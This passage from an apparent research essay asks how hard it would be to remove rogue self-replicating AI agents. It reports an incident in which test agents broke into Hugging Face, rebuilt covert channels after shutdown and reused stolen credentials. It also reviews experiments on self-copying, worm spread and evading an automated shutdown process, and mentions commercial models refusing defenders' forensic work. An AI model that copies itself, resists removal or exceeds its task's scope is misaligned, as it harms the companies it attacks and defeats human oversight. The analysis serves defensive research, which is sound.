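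Even so, propaganda still reached Twitter every day. On 3 April 2017, the researchers found 153 accounts sharing that day's material, including 50 that supporters had created that evening to share it. By the end of the next day, only 24% of those 50 and 35% of all 153 were left, but supporters had already made about 50 new accounts for the next batch. Twitter suspended very few of the surviving accounts over the following 48 hours. Most of the accounts were removed quickly and the rest slowly, as happened with the Mirai infections.

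A propaganda account serves its purpose within a day, but an agent that took ten days to make a copy could not survive if it usually lost its only account within a day or two. But defenders would have trouble acting that fast against agents. Twitter could find the propaganda accounts because they published links that gave them away, and an agent has no reason to draw attention to itself.

The move to Telegram also makes the campaign's overall success hard to judge. Telegram said it closed about 70 Islamic State channels a day in March 2017 and 422 a day in the first five months of 2018. Like Facebook's removal counts, these figures don't show how many channels remained.

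### Would the alarm come early?

These cases support the claim that a strong effort removes more, at least when the right company makes it. It is less certain that defenders would make such an effort against rogue agents, especially while there were few of them.

Anderson and colleagues point out that terrorists want attention, while online fraudsters try to be invisible so that police leave them alone. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that cybercriminals used to avoid causing death or injury for this reason, though attacks that shut down hospitals have since become common. AI agents could end up just as discreet without planning to, because if defenders remove the conspicuous ones first, most of the survivors will be hard to notice.

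An agent that supported itself through small frauds would resemble criminals who already do. Several people told Hutchings and colleagues that it was hard to interest police in phishing because nobody could tell how much any one offender had stolen. A police officer said that impersonated companies rarely reported such crimes because they did not want the public to associate them with fraud. If 100 copies of an agent each cheated a few people, police might see several hundred minor cases without connecting them.

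Removing rogue agents would be much harder if defenders recognised the problem late. In the earlier example, where each agent makes a new copy every ten days and lasts 20 days, ten agents would become 10,000 in about 138 days. If nobody recognised the problem until then, defenders would spend four and a half months on the ordinary effort and begin the strong one with 1,000 times as many copies to find.

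Even a spectacular attack might not bring the right response at once. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former US officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the organisers told them that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

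In every run, participants spent much of the first part debating who was responsible, because the answer would change their response. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had. Since they could not easily do both, they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. They also asked for a faster way to identify an attacker and a channel for discussing rogue AI with China before any crisis.

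Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence that real agents would be unstoppable, because the organisers had written a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. The organisers also told participants the culprit after a week, so the exercise can't show how long investigators would need to identify it. Participants' comments about preparation are more informative. They considered the government poor at shutting down selected systems, and did not know which ones to disconnect first or what the side effects would be.

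### How far a government could go

If ordinary measures failed, governments could consider extreme ones. Some participants in the exercise raised the idea of electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines that option and two others for a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens an imminent catastrophe:

- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion far above the ground would send out a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very wide area.
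- **A global internet shutdown.** This would cut the AI's copies off from one another and from new machines.
- **Specialised "tool AI".** Defenders would release AI systems built to fight the rogue one.

Vermeer found none of these measures reliable and warned of severe collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also disable hospitals and water pumps, while a copy of an agent on an unplugged disk in a shielded room could survive. Segerie argued that an internet shutdown would not stop agents that were already running. Defenders would also lose their usual way of reaching hosting companies. A defensive AI would have to enter other people's computers and might itself become hard to control.

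Governments would also use such measures only against a very serious threat. No government is likely to destroy its own power grid over a few thousand agents committing small frauds. These measures are therefore irrelevant to agents that keep a low profile, and by the time agents were dangerous enough to justify them, there might be too many copies for the measures to work.

### Which obstacles more effort would remove

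More money and staff would noticeably improve routine removal. Abuse teams could read more reports, police could investigate more than a handful of networks, and somebody could follow up after a takedown. The gap between the phishing sites and the pharmacies shows that attention matters at least as much. In these respects, rogue agents that alarmed governments would have a harder time than botnets have had.

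Borders would remain a problem. Defenders can avoid slow requests between police forces by writing directly to hosts abroad, as the banks' contractors did, but this works only if the hosts are willing to help. More police funding would do little to stop an agent on a server in an uncooperative country.

Money would help defenders identify targets only up to a point. It can pay for better detection tools, which work well when the targets share an obvious sign, like the propaganda links on Twitter. The tools would work much less well against an agent that behaved like a lawful customer.

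If defenders acted faster and on weaker evidence, they would probably harm more bystanders. One person who removes websites for a living told Hutchings and colleagues that about 20% of hosting companies take down a whole site when only a few of its pages are criminal. If such mistakes became more common, public support for takedowns might not last.

The argument from weak effort is therefore partly right, because the long lives of neglected botnets are poor evidence about how long agents would last if governments were determined to remove them. But where defenders did try hard, they suppressed abuse without eradicating it. Phishing pages came down within hours and Islamic State accounts within days, and people kept making new ones. Rogue agents that defenders had identified would have to make their own replacements at that pace, which many probably could not do, but unidentified agents would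 not need to.

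## What has happened when AI agents spread or were removed

There is much less evidence about AI agents than about botnets, but we can use it without reasoning by analogy. It comes from one intrusion into a real company, three laboratory studies of copying, and a cryptocurrency project whose agents paid their own expenses. The intrusion is the only case in which people tried to remove the agents.

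### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) attributes the attack to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and says it had relaxed their safeguards for the test.

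The table gives the main dates, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to test agents scanning its research network; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
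| 11 July | Agents first get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The activity at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

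In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) writes that the attack began on 9 July, when the agents were already preparing it from accounts on other services.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before the developer did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

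The agents therefore had about two days inside Hugging Face, most of them over a weekend. That is well under the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intruder. But these agents were easy to notice because they took more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which failed, and an agent that did less would have left fewer signs.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told local police about the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It was unclear whether or when the FBI also received a report. Hugging Face expelled the agents itself, so the case provides little evidence of how fast police could act.

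Hugging Face staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the record of the attack, but the models refused much of the work because the material looked like hacking. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Defenders facing a population of agents that doubled every few days would need to know about this problem before the emergency began.

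### Why OpenAI took longer

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered. They cleared the channel the agents had been using, but the agents had built another by 8 July. This resembles a takedown that seizes a botnet's servers but leaves its operators free, because OpenAI removed the agents' means of communication and then restarted the same kind of models on the same kind of task.

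After the agents were expelled from Hugging Face, they turned back to OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain access. Removing an agent may therefore achieve little if its notes and stolen credentials stay where another agent can find them.

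The final cleanup took more than a week. On 20 July staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the prototype's model family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had overlooked a model running in its own data centres for six days, so a count of agents on other people's machines would probably be much less complete.

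Even so, the incident does not test whether rogue agents could survive. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. The outside accounts the agents had taken over could store files and relay traffic, but could not replace the models. The agents were like an API-dependent agent with only one possible supplier. To outlast the shutdown, they would have needed another model and somewhere to run it.

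Experts also disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward says the agents were asked to do something and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. For removal, it matters more that OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but took nine days to learn that they had broken into another company.

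### Copying between weak servers

The experiment by Air and colleagues is the best evidence on whether a model can break into a machine and install a working copy there. In each of more than 1,000 trials, an agent had to find the flaw in a web application, extract login details, copy a model and its harness to the new machine, and start them. A trial succeeded only if the copied model answered requests.

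Commercial models could not copy their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model. The table excludes trials in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Model copied | Trials | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen | 85 | 0% |
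| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 48 | 33% |

Anthropic released the three Claude models between May 2025 and February 2026. Most of the improvement was in copying the model rather than hacking the target. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 trials but produced only two working copies, because it usually failed to transfer the model or get it running.

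Excluding refusals changes some of the figures a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all trials. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the researchers worded the task. The rate that excludes refusals is the better guide for a rogue agent that is already trying to spread.

The copies succeeded less often than the original. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of trials at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each step used different targets, so it isn't clear whether the copies were worse or the targets were harder. At 6%, an agent would need about 16 attempts for each new copy. That might not slow it much if attempts take few resources and nobody is watching, but every failed attempt also gives defenders something to detect.

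No defender was active in these trials. Each target had one simple flaw and had useful login details within the agent's reach, and the researchers gave the agent each target's address. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They ended their longest chain, which crossed servers on three continents, after three copies, and each copy had to last only long enough to make the next one.

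### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues gave their worm much longer to spread. They released one copy into an isolated imitation of a company network, with 33 servers, workstations and household-type devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23 machines and installed itself on 20 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded, so the worm relied heavily on repeated attempts. The number of copies, including the original, doubled about every day and a half on average.

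However, the growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential, and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. With so few machines, the copies may have run short of easy targets almost immediately. An experiment on several thousand machines would better test whether such a worm can grow as Segerie expects.

In the main runs, the worm's copies also did not have to supply their own computing power. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors, so all the copies shared a pool of them. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its model on a captured machine and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers had also built tools that packaged and launched new copies, which made replication easier than it would be for an agent without such tools.

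The worm could exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Three extra machines had such flaws. Given public descriptions of them, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders who rely on patching would therefore have to patch soon after a flaw becomes public, which many organisations fail to do.

On several occasions, a copy also rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attack, although nobody had told the worm to improve itself. This somewhat supports the worry that self-editing copies would become so different that no single method could disable them all. However, Guan and colleagues did not measure how different the copies became, and all of them still ran on the same model.

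Here too, no machine had antivirus software or any other active defence, and every machine had at least one planted flaw. Guan and colleagues argue that the surviving copies could reinfect any machines that defenders cleaned. The design makes this plausible, but the runs didn't test it, because nobody disabled any machines. Recovery would depend on how quickly defenders worked. They would have found this worm easier to detect than a criminal's, because the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding it.

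The obvious next experiment is to delete copies at a fixed rate while the worm spreads, then raise the rate in later runs until the worm dies out. This would directly measure the removal rate needed to eradicate the worm, at least on one network.

### Copying under threat of removal

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* placed each agent on a cluster of linked computers with instructions to keep a service running. During the test, an automated process, not a person, kept shutting down instances of the service to free resources. To succeed, the agent had to notice the losses and set up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down.

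The researchers tested 21 model versions, none newer than May 2025. The percentages below are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each comes from about ten trials.

| Model | Made at least one new copy | Moved to a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
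| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 80% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 versions never moved to a separate deployment. Many responded by making more copies in the same place, where the process kept deleting them. Replicating quickly does little to help agents that keep all their copies where defenders are already looking.

Some models also made far more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 went above three instances in 90% of its trials. On a rented or hijacked server, the extra copies would increase the bill or the load and make the agent easier to notice.

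The shutdown process was much weaker than a real defender. It shut down instances in one known place and never searched for others, so an agent could escape it by moving once. A person who noticed the new deployment could have deleted that too. The agents were following an instruction to keep the service available, so the test does not show that they would try to preserve themselves without that instruction. Newer models would very probably do better, so the low scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

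### Agents that paid their own way

Spore.fun, a cryptocurrency project that began in 2024, has come closer to a self-supporting population of agents outside a laboratory. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that the project's agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and produce successors. They run on protected hardware that can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who launched it.

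*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes rules under which an agent could produce two offspring once its token reached a total market value of $500,000. Token holders voted on the offspring's traits. If the token's value fell too low, the agent "died" and its remaining money went to its parent.

Some agents survived under these rules and others died out. Their descendants grew to behave differently from one another, partly because of what they read on social media.

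These agents stopped running when people lost interest in their tokens. Nobody was trying to remove them, so this is not evidence about removal. It gives some support to the view that many rogue agents would fail for lack of money before any defender found them. But the rules shut down agents with worthless tokens even though they might still have been able to pay for their servers by doing other work.

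The surviving agents are weak evidence too, because people created the project, voted on the offspring and bought the tokens, in many cases probably hoping to resell them at a profit. An agent funded by these purchases had not shown that it could earn a steady income from customers. To compare Spore.fun with the model of copying and removal, researchers would need to know how long each agent lasted, how much of its costs it covered, and whether new agents kept appearing after the publicity faded.

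Hu and Fangting argue that an agent of this kind stops only when it runs out of money, and that it then remains as a dormant copy that anyone can restart, even years later, by putting money in its wallet.

### Is there a population outside the laboratory?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, judged in February 2026 that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in laboratories. All the agents in the replication and worm experiments stayed in closed test environments or on servers the researchers had rented. The Hugging Face intrusion happened outside the laboratory, but on the developer's own hardware.

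AI models are improving quickly. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, whose measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

To keep running, an agent mostly has to do fairly short tasks, such as renting a server or replacing a closed account. The length of these tasks is probably not the main obstacle, but the agent's reliability may be. If an agent had to replace its only account once a week and succeeded half the time, it would last two weeks on average. Several copies with separate accounts would last longer, because one failure would not stop them all. Some tasks, such as persuading a payment company to open an account, may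 also be harder for an agent than writing a program.

Models have also become better at hacking. OpenAI cites tests by the same institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that such models can also break into a real company's servers.

This weakens one objection to the earlier experiments, that their agents attacked only easy targets. It does not show that agents could stay on a defended network, because Hugging Face expelled these agents in about two days. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a commercial OpenAI model, so an agent that used it would depend on OpenAI for access. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and an agent with enough hardware could run the open-source ones itself.

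As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a self-sustaining population of ownerless agents outside a laboratory. This is fairly good evidence that no large one exists, because thousands of agents running capable models would use a lot of expensive hardware, and somebody would probably have noticed the bills, the traffic or the victims.

It is much weaker evidence against a few dozen quiet agents persisting. OpenAI had access to its own agents' logs and hardware, and still took nine days to discover that they had entered Hugging Face. A hosting company that found one strange program on a customer's server might delete it and tell nobody. According to Booth, even OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what its agents had done. California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than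 $1 billion in damage.
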